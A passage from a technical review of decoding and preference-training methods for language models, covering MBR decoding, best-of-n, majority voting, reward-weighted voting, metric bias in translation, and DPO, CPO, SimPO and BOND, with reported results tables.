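MBR with Prometheus combines two things, a search for agreement and a trained judge of quality. Several of the experiments help to separate them.

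ROUGE and BERTScore don't take the task into account, so their gains come from agreement alone. On AlpacaEval, those gains were about two-fifths as large as Prometheus's. In a second test, Llama 3.1 models were told to read all 30 of their own samples and pick the most consistent one, without considering quality. This method, universal self-consistency, gained 2.4 points on average, against 4.9 for MBR with Prometheus on the same models. The models may well have considered quality anyway, but both tests suggest that agreement accounts for up to half of the improvement on chat.

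The judge alone is less useful than the judge combined with agreement. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with five more judges:

| Judge | Best of 30 | MBR |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| JudgeLM 7B | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| JudgeLM 33B | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | +0.06 | +0.41 |

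Every judge did better in MBR. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because judges are more accurate when they have a reference answer, even if it is only another sample, and because averaging evens out individual mistakes.

The second explanation is that MBR averages about 30 grades for each candidate, while best-of-n uses one grade on a coarse scale, which leaves many candidates tied for first place. This difference has little to do with consensus, so giving best-of-n 30 independent grades per candidate would be a fairer test of whether agreement itself matters.

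Best-of-n can do as well as MBR if it has a better scorer. With Starling-RM-7B, a reward model that gives continuous scores, best-of-n gained 0.34 on MT-Bench, slightly more than the 0.28 that MBR gained with Prometheus. A developer with a strong reward model for the task therefore has little reason to prefer consensus. MBR also takes more computation, since with 30 samples it makes about 900 comparisons, while best-of-n needs only 30 scores. This is one reason Wu and colleagues also trained models to produce the chosen outputs directly.

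### Adding consensus to a reward

Agreement can also restrain an unreliable reward model. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, choose the sample that maximizes

$$r(x,y) + w\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y, y_j).$$

If the weight w is 0, this is best-of-n, and as w grows it approaches MBR. A response that gets a high score because of an error in the reward model is often unlike the other samples, so the second term counts against it.

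The experiments used up to 128 responses per prompt from Mistral 7B and Dolly 3B, two models tuned on demonstrations, with embedding similarity as the utility. Selection used one of three weak reward models, and a stronger one, Eurus, scored the selected responses. The weak models' rankings of responses correlated with Eurus's at 0.32 to 0.40. The combined rule beat both best-of-n and MBR in most settings on AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF. As expected, its choices scored lower than best-of-n's on the reward model used for selection, but higher on Eurus.

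The benefit is larger when the reward model is poorer. When Jinnai and colleagues selected with one reward model and graded with a closely related one (correlation 0.66), the best w was close to 0 and the combined rule had little or no advantage. Developers therefore need some trusted judgments to set w, although 10 prompts were enough to beat best-of-n in these experiments, which used no human raters.

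One of their side experiments bears directly on the value of high-probability responses. Instead of average similarity, they added the response's log-probability to the reward:

$$r(x,y) + w \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

With w as β, the most probable response under an ideally tuned model maximizes this quantity over all responses. Maximizing it over 128 samples improved on best-of-n only marginally. So among ordinary samples, the response most probable under that model would be about as good as the one with the highest reward, and choosing it would give little protection against the reward model's errors.

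Log-probability fails as a safeguard because it is only weakly related to whether a response is typical in meaning. Jinnai and colleagues placed each response in a space of up to ten dimensions derived from its embedding and measured its distance from the centre of the samples. This distance correlated at between −0.57 and −0.85 with average similarity, but only at about 0.1 with log-probability. The correlation with similarity is partly built in, since both measures come from the same embeddings. The weak correlation with log-probability is more informative, and fits with how heavily log-probability depends on length and exact wording.

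### Samples that fall into distinct kinds

Agreement among samples is a poor guide to quality when good responses come in several kinds. Suppose a customer reports a faulty router, and the prompt asks for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Five of ten samples give steps, four give an email and one mixes the two. Responses of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8 and responses of different kinds 0.2, while the mixed response has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the others.

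| Candidate | Expected utility | Expected utility, ignoring similarities below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Email | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Mixture | 0.64 | 0.10 |

Standard MBR returns the mixture, which breaks the instruction and does not closely resemble any group of samples. The prompt comes from *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025), which shows MBR with BLEURT selecting the mixture.

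To see how often MBR chooses the best response of its kind, they built 3,000 sets of responses with OLMo 2 13B Instruct. The responses in each set differed in one respect: what the speaker was doing (such as asking or offering), the emotion expressed, or the format. Each set had 25 responses of each kind. MBR's choice from the full set matched its choice from the responses of that kind alone in 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT.

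Eikema and colleagues tested three remedies:

1. The cut-off replaces every similarity below a threshold with a small constant, as in the last column of the table.
2. Clustering sorts the samples into kinds and applies MBR within the largest one.
3. Structure embeddings multiply each similarity by a second one, which compares only the kind of response.

The last two remedies need an embedding model trained to recognize kinds. On the constructed sets, these two raised the share of best-of-kind choices by 28 to 39 points, while the cut-off raised it by 6 to 12. Eikema and colleagues also applied the same settings to ordinary chat benchmarks, drawing 30 samples per prompt from OLMo 2 13B. They used Prometheus to judge the results against text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, on AlpacaEval and against GPT-4o on MT-Bench.

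| Benchmark | Standard MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, first question | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, with follow-up | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The largest gain, 13.7 points for the cut-off, is hard to attribute to the intended mechanism, because the cut-off was the weakest remedy on the constructed sets and its advantage disappeared with the follow-up question. MT-Bench has 80 questions, so 13.7 points is about 11 questions. Eikema and colleagues also checked whether the remedies helped more on prompts whose samples varied more in kind, and found no clear trend. The constructed sets show that standard MBR often chooses a compromise, but it is less clear how much that harms ordinary chat.

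### Majority voting

For a question with a single right answer, researchers usually sample many step-by-step responses from the model, extract the final answer from each and return the most common one. This is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 if two responses reach the same final answer and 0 otherwise, so responses that reach the same answer by different reasoning still count as votes for that answer.

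As the number of samples grows, majority voting returns the model's most probable final answer. This is quite different from returning the most probable full response, because an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that reach it. The most probable answer is often good even if the most probable full response is degenerate.

Voting magnifies whatever lead an answer has. With only two possible answers, a majority of 15 votes is right 79% of the time if the right answer has a probability of 60%, but only 21% of the time if it has a probability of 40%. With enough votes, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one.

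Reinforcement learning can raise single-sample accuracy without changing the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, where one wrong answer is more common. Single samples are right 55% of the time, and a vote over many samples is right 75% of the time. If training only makes the model give its most common answer more often, single-sample accuracy can also reach 75%, but voting accuracy doesn't change. Voting accuracy rises only if training makes the right answer the most common one on questions where a wrong answer was. Measuring both accuracies before and after training therefore shows how much of an improvement is sharpening and how much is correction.

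The distinction matters most when the vote supplies the reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) compares two training runs of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same mathematics problems.

One run rewarded correct answers, and the other rewarded agreement with the majority of 16 samples. The majority was often wrong. In one count over 256 prompts, the model gave both right and wrong answers on 125 prompts, and the majority was wrong on 41 of those. In a second count over 256 prompts, the majority was wrong on 81 of 165 such prompts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* nevertheless argues that training on votes tracks training on true correctness. The runs lasted only 26 steps, so they don't show whether wrong majorities would do more damage over longer training.

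### Votes weighted by reward

A reward model can give some votes more weight than others. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, take the average utility over the ideal tuned model instead of the model that wrote the samples. They can't sample from the ideal model, so they weight each existing sample by how much tuning would favour it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}}{\sum_{k} e^{r(x,y_k)/\beta}}\; u(y, y_j).$$

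Soft best-of-n uses the same weights to pick one sample at random, while here they set how much each sample counts in the vote. In the following example, ten samples give three answers to a problem, and the last column uses β = 0.1.

| Final answer | Samples | Reward of each | Votes × reward | Share of weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 12% |
| 15 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 46% |
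| 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 42% |

Plain voting and the common method of multiplying votes by reward both return 12. Best-of-n returns 9. The new rule returns 15, which has both some support and a high reward. It would match best-of-n if β were very small and plain voting if β were very large.

Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested the rule with up to 256 samples from five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scored by process reward models. On MATH500, neither of the older methods, best-of-n and reward-multiplied voting, was always better than the other. Best-of-n did much better with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, where the reward model was much stronger than the model writing the solutions. The new rule roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods in nearly every case, and its clearest gains over reward-multiplied voting were on IBM's Granite models. It needed a suitable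 β, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 depending on the pair of models.

On HumanEval's programming tasks, exact matching performed very poorly because two correct programs are rarely identical. Using ROUGE as the utility worked better, but best-of-n was still the strongest of the older methods. The new rule performed similarly to best-of-n.

The weights can also determine when to stop sampling. One version of the method keeps drawing samples until their total weight, before rescaling, reaches a target. With Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a single sample was enough for all but the hardest 15% of problems. On code, a reward model trained for mathematics gave low scores throughout, so this version needed many samples regardless of difficulty.

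### Translation and bias towards the metric

In translation, the usual utilities are neural metrics such as COMET and BLEURT, which are trained to predict human ratings of translations. Some also take the source sentence as input, so, like Prometheus, they measure quality as well as agreement.

As with reward models, a metric used to choose a translation can't reliably grade it. Averaging over many samples reduces the metric's random errors, but not a consistent bias towards a certain style of translation, so translations in that style are more likely to get the highest average.

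*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls this metric interference and studies it in Tower-v2, a language model for translation. In the experiments, the 7-billion-parameter version generates 20 candidates per sentence, and one is chosen using COMET, BLEURT, BLEU or chrF (which compares short runs of characters). The baseline is greedy decoding. Using 50 candidates and the 70-billion-parameter version led to similar conclusions.

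*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports that a larger pool of samples generally improves translations but also makes the decoder more likely to pick one that scores well only because of the metric's quirks. This bias, a form of reward over-optimization in consensus decoding, appeared with every utility and variant of MBR tested, and in summarization as well as translation.

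Human evaluation supports MBR for translation despite the bias. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* cites four studies from 2022 and 2023 in which people preferred translations chosen by MBR or similar rules using quality metrics over greedy or nucleus-sampled ones. Those studies predate Tower-v2, so they don't show how large the advantage is for current models, whose greedy translations are better.

### When consensus fails

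Consensus reflects what the model tends to write, which may not be what raters prefer. If most samples repeat the same misconception, MBR and majority voting both return it, and drawing more samples makes that outcome more certain.

Errors do less harm to a vote when they are scattered across different answers. In the karate problem, only 11% of Qwen2's samples gave the right answer, but a vote would still select it as long as no single wrong answer was more common.

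A response that raters prefer loses in the same way if it appears in only a minority of samples. Suppose 70% of a model's replies to a request for feedback are vague praise and 30% are specific criticism, which most raters would prefer. A utility based on similarity favours the praise. Using a judge as the utility may not help, because most of the reference answers it is given are also vague praise. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus response may not be the best one, and expect small judges to stop being useful for very strong models and complex tasks.

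Consensus across several models can remove errors that only one of them makes. Daheim and colleagues pooled samples from models with different parameters and found that this improved outputs and reduced hallucinations, with larger gains when the models' predictions were more diverse. They also used low expected utility as a signal to withhold an answer. If ten samples had a similarity of only 0.2 to one another, the best candidate's expected utility would be 0.28, which would suggest that the model has no consistent answer. This signal can't detect a misconception shared across the samples, because those samples agree.

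## Training a model so that one greedy pass gives the preferred output

Best-of-n and MBR decoding generate many responses to return one. The leading system in a 2024 translation competition sampled 100 translations per prompt from a 70-billion-parameter model, which Wu, Lei and Monz call impractical for online use. Other methods select among responses during training, so that a single greedy or beam search pass returns a response of similar quality.

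DPO trains a model to give the preferred output under greedy decoding only indirectly. Its implicit reward depends on a response's probability relative to the reference model, whereas greedy decoding and beam search use only the tuned model's probabilities. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) measured this mismatch on UltraFeedback training pairs. Among the pairs where a DPO model's implicit reward favoured the preferred response, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability per token in almost half.

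### Rewarding a response's own probability

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) removes the reference model from DPO's loss. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, designed it for translation. For a preferred translation y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x).$$

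The first term is DPO's loss with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. The reference terms cancel, so this term depends on which response is more probable now, whereas DPO's loss depends on how far the odds have moved from the reference model's. The second term rewards a high probability for the preferred translation, which counteracts the fall in probability that DPO often causes.

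DPO and CPO differ most on pairs that the model initially ranks wrongly. In the earlier example of a 50-nat error at β = 0.1, DPO's gradient almost vanishes before the model ranks the pair correctly. The first term of CPO's loss starts at 5.0, compared with 0.69 for DPO, and its gradient keeps at least half of its initial strength until the ranking is corrected.

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translator, on about 2,000 sentences for each of ten translation directions. Each sentence had three translations, one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. Two quality models scored all three, and the highest- and lowest-scoring translations became the preference pair. The table gives average XCOMET scores.

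| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ALMA's own | 92.8 | 86.7 |
| Imitating the preferred translations | 92.5 | 88.4 |
| DPO | 92.3 | 86.6 |
| CPO | 94.1 | 89.1 |

XCOMET also helped choose the pairs, so the human ratings are stronger evidence than its scores. On 400 translations from Chinese into English, bilingual raters scored the CPO model's version higher than the original model's in 37.5% of cases, lower in 22.2%, and the same in the rest.

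Xu and colleagues also tried rejected translations made by deleting and swapping words in the preferred ones. CPO improved translation from English much less with these. It seems to work better when the rejected translation is good but slightly worse than the preferred one than when it is obviously damaged.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO), the method that Meng and colleagues propose, also drops the reference model but divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, |y|:

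$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

The margin γ sets how much more probable per token the preferred response must be than the rejected one. With the typical settings β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss on a pair falls below 0.69 only when the geometric mean of the preferred response's token probabilities is more than 1.65 times that of the rejected response.

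Meng and colleagues compared the methods on chat. The "base" models had learned only from demonstrations before preference tuning, while the "Instruct" models were their developers' finished chat versions. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
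| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPO without dividing by length | 11.9 | 19.1 | | |

CPO did worse than DPO in all four settings, although it had beaten DPO in translation. A likely reason is that two translations of a sentence are about equally long, whereas chat responses vary in length and raters often prefer the longer one. To make a long response more probable in total than a short one, training has to inflate its token probabilities. CPO's responses were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and SimPO produced long, repetitive text when the division by length was removed.

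Raising SimPO's target margin γ increased the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins also made the preferred responses less probable, a side effect that DPO can also have.

### Learning from MBR's choices

A developer can also run a compute-intensive decoding rule on many prompts and train the model on the results. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues, 2023) did this with an English-German translator of 375 million parameters. For each source sentence, the researchers drew 256 translations and selected one with either MBR or a quality estimation (QE) model, which scores a translation without a human reference. They then trained the translator on the selected translations.

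With beam search, the original model scored 57.8 on COMET. Decoding with MBR raised this to 59.4. Training the model on its own MBR translations of 200,000 web sentences raised its beam search score to 59.9, and training it on its own QE selections raised it to 60.5. After MBR training, a single beam search pass did slightly better than the original model's MBR decoding, which takes more compute and had supplied the training data. In a smaller run, training on the model's own beam search outputs lowered the score to 57.1, so the gain came from the selection and not from extra training.

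Professional translators confirmed the improvement for a model first trained on human translations. Further training on its own outputs, selected by quality estimation (QE), lowered its average error score from 1.18 to 1.10. The original model with beam search scored 1.42.

Imitation uses only the winning translation, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) also trained on the losing ones in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They ranked each sentence's sampled translations by expected utility under BLEURT and ran DPO on pairs from that ranking. On Chinese-English news, the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ-mt scored 77.0 on COMET with a beam of 4, and 78.3 with MBR over 32 samples. After DPO, it scored 78.7 with a beam of 4.

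Their tests of β do not fully support the theory that a low β makes the most probable output better. The scores below come from a variant with different pairs.

| β | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

At β = 0.1, scores rose on the metric used to rank the pairs but fell sharply on the other two, and Yang and colleagues noticed repetitive translations. The low β apparently let errors in the learned reward outweigh the reference model, and a beam of 4 was wide enough to find translations that those errors favored.

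Wu, Fernandes and colleagues trained Llama 2 for chat on 3,000 demonstrations, then ran three rounds of DPO. In each round the model wrote 12 responses to each of 3,000 new prompts, the Prometheus judge scored them by MBR, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and scores for the first question of each MT-Bench conversation, with GPT-4o as the judge.

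| Training and decoding | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, greedy | 5.2 | 8.2 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Demonstrations only, MBR over 30 samples | 10.0 | 13.6 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| DPO on pairs scored without references, greedy | 6.4 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| DPO on pairs scored by MBR, greedy | 8.9 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |

With greedy decoding, the 13-billion-parameter model gained 7.1 points on AlpacaEval and 0.90 on MT-Bench. On both benchmarks, it scored higher than its earlier version did with MBR decoding. The smaller model beat its earlier version with MBR decoding only on MT-Bench. Gains were largest on writing and smaller on mathematics and code, perhaps because the training prompts leaned towards writing.

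When the 7-billion-parameter model only imitated the MBR winners, its AlpacaEval score reached 6.5 after three rounds, compared with 8.9 for DPO, so the losing responses carried useful information. This result doesn't show that imitation is a poor method in general, since Finkelstein and colleagues had far more prompts and chose among 256 candidates instead of 12.

### Training towards the best-of-n distribution

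Best-of-n can serve as a training target in the same way. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show that the best-of-n distribution is itself the optimum of an RLHF objective, with β = 1/(n − 1) and a reward of about

$$\log F(y),$$

where F(y) is again the chance that a sample from the reference model scores no higher than y. (The exact reward includes a small correction for repeated samples.) Because of the logarithm, a response gains as much reward by moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th as from the 10th to the top, so the objective is mainly one of avoiding bad responses. Rescaling the reward model's scores changes nothing, because only their order matters.

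A model π can be trained to match the best-of-n distribution π_n by minimizing either of two divergences. Imitating best-of-n outputs minimizes KL(π_n ‖ π), which penalizes the model for missing anything best-of-n would return and can leave its probability spread too widely. Minimizing the reverse, KL(π ‖ π_n), uses the model's own samples and penalizes those that best-of-n would rarely return, which can make the model collapse onto a few outputs. BOND minimizes a weighted sum of the two. In a summarization test with n = 8, an even mixture lowered both divergences and raised the summaries' reward ranks about as much as minimizing KL(π ‖ π_n) alone.

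Sampling from the target takes a lot of compute when n is large, so the practical version of BOND repeatedly trains the model towards the best of 2 samples from a recent copy of itself, then updates the copy. The best of 2 samples from a best-of-2 model is equivalent to the best of 4 from the original, so ten perfect rounds would reach the best of 1,024, along with the over-optimization that comes with a large n. *BOND* reports that Gemma models trained this way had a better trade-off between reward and divergence than models trained with standard reinforcement learning. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) also turns best-of-n into a fine-tuning method, and criticizes BOND's approach for estimating log F too crudely.

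### Making probability track quality

The translation training that Wu, Lei and Monz tested in 2025 uses the quality scores themselves, not just the best and worst. For k translations of a sentence with log-probabilities z₁ to z_k and quality scores q₁ to q_k, the main term of the loss is the negative correlation,

$$-\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{z_i - \mu_z}{\sigma_z} \cdot \frac{q_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_q},$$

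where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. A second term trains the model to imitate the best translation, because correlation alone ignores the absolute level of the probabilities.

CPO stopped improving beyond about 8 translations per sentence, while correlation training continued to benefit from more. Training these models only to imitate the best translation barely helped. The trained 13-billion-parameter model's log-probabilities predicted expert ratings of English-German translations better than CometKiwi did, a model built for that purpose. Without this training, moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters had made little difference to how well log-probability predicted quality.

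This training let a beam of 5 match the best of 100 samples. Human raters favoured the retrained model in Russian as well as Chinese, scoring it higher on 93 of 200 Russian translations and lower on 44. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that production systems typically use beams of 4 to 10, so a beam of 5 is within the range used commercially.

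### What perfect training would make most probable

A model's greedy output can improve without its most probable output improving. One way to compare the methods is to ask which output each would make most probable if training fitted its loss perfectly, with unlimited data on every possible response.

| Training | Most probable output of the ideal model |
|---|---|
| DPO | The highest log π_ref + r/β |
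| CPO's first term alone | The highest reward |
| SimPO, ignoring the margin | A compromise between high reward and short length |
| Imitating MBR's choices | The string that MBR returns most often |
| Matching best-of-n | Roughly the highest log π_ref + (n − 1) log F |
| Correlation with quality | Undetermined outside the sampled translations |

CPO's first term gives the strongest assurance that the model's most probable output is the preferred one, because there is no reference model whose probabilities could outweigh the reward. It gives no assurance about sampled outputs, which can turn into nonsense without a reference model, as Xiao and colleagues found.

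SimPO's guarantee is about average log-probability per token, but the mode is the response with the highest total log-probability. Suppose a good 100-token response averages −0.5 per token and has a reward 7 points higher than an empty response, which corresponds to preference odds of about 1,100 to 1. At β = 2, a perfect fit makes the empty response's average 3.5 nats lower, or −4. But the empty response contains only the end-of-sequence token, so its total is also −4, while the good response's total is −50. The empty response is still the mode, and the model would return it in about 2% of samples. A beam search that divides total log-probability by length would rank the two correctly.

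The best-of-n target can remove a bad mode with few samples. In the earlier example, a good answer has 1,000 phrasings with probability 0.0008 each, and a refusal has probability 0.05. Suppose the phrasings tie for the highest score and the refusal scores lowest. Best-of-n then returns the refusal only if every sample is the refusal. The probability of this is 0.0025 at n = 2, still above the 0.00096 of each phrasing. At n = 3 it falls to 0.000125, and each phrasing is more probable than the refusal.

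Correlation training gives no such assurance. If four translations have quality scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 and log-probabilities of −24, −22, −20 and −18, the correlation is perfect. An empty output with a log-probability of −10 would still be the mode, but it would not affect the loss unless it was sampled. The sampling rules are designed to exclude improbable tokens, which makes the empty output even less likely to be sampled.

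*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* trains a model on samples from its own power distribution. It proves a bound on how closely the trained model approaches one that puts nearly all its probability on the original model's most probable response, which may not be the response raters prefer. On reasoning tasks, the trained model matched or exceeded power sampling in a single ordinary pass. But if the original model's most probable response is an empty string, successful training would make the model return empty strings.

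In practice, these methods can miss rare bad strings, as RLHF can. If an empty response always scores lowest and has a probability of 10^-12 under the reference model, the best-of-4 distribution gives it a probability of 10^-48. But leaving it at 10^-12 in the trained model adds less than 10^-10 nats to either of BOND's divergences.

### The cost in variety

These studies report quality but not how varied the trained models' samples are, so the loss of diversity mostly has to be inferred. Finkelstein and colleagues provide a clue, because they decoded their trained translators in three ways. The models below had first learned from human translations, and the sampling rule excluded tokens with a probability under 0.02. The scores are from COMET.

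| Source of the selected translations | Beam search | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, QE | 61.1 | 61.2 | 57.1 |
| The model itself, MBR | 61.5 | 60.9 | 57.8 |
| PaLM 2, a larger model, QE | 62.4 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| PaLM 2, MBR | 63.6 | 62.7 | 58.9 |

Sampling from these models scored 3 to 6 points lower than greedy decoding. If training had concentrated nearly all the probability on one translation, the two would have scored about the same. The models therefore still spread their probability widely, and many of their samples were worse than their greedy output. Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that training helps a model make better local decisions as it writes.

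Repeated best-of-n training could reduce the variety of a model's samples even more. Suppose a model writes two styles equally often, and the reward model always scores style A slightly higher than style B. Best-of-2 keeps the higher-scoring response however small the margin, so if training reproduces the best-of-2 distribution exactly, style B falls to 25% of samples after one round, 6% after two and 0.4% after three. This doesn't affect a user who sees only greedy output, because greedy decoding already returns one response per prompt. It does matter to anyone who wants samples to reflect disagreement, or who plans to run best-of-n or majority voting on the trained model.

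### Greedy path or true mode

None of these studies searched for the exact mode of a trained model, so they show that greedy and narrow-beam outputs improved, but not whether the mode did. Wu, Lei and Monz acknowledge this limitation, describing exact search as computationally intractable. They did not try beams as wide as 200 because of the computation required.

Exact search may be feasible for TowerInstruct-Mistral 7B, one of the translators that Wu, Lei and Monz retrained. Yoshida and colleagues ran it for 1,000 prompts on LLaMA models that also have 7 billion parameters. Running the search on short sentences before and after correlation training would show whether the share of empty modes falls. Training on full-length outputs could well lower it, as it seems to have done for Alpaca and Guanaco, though both still had some empty modes.
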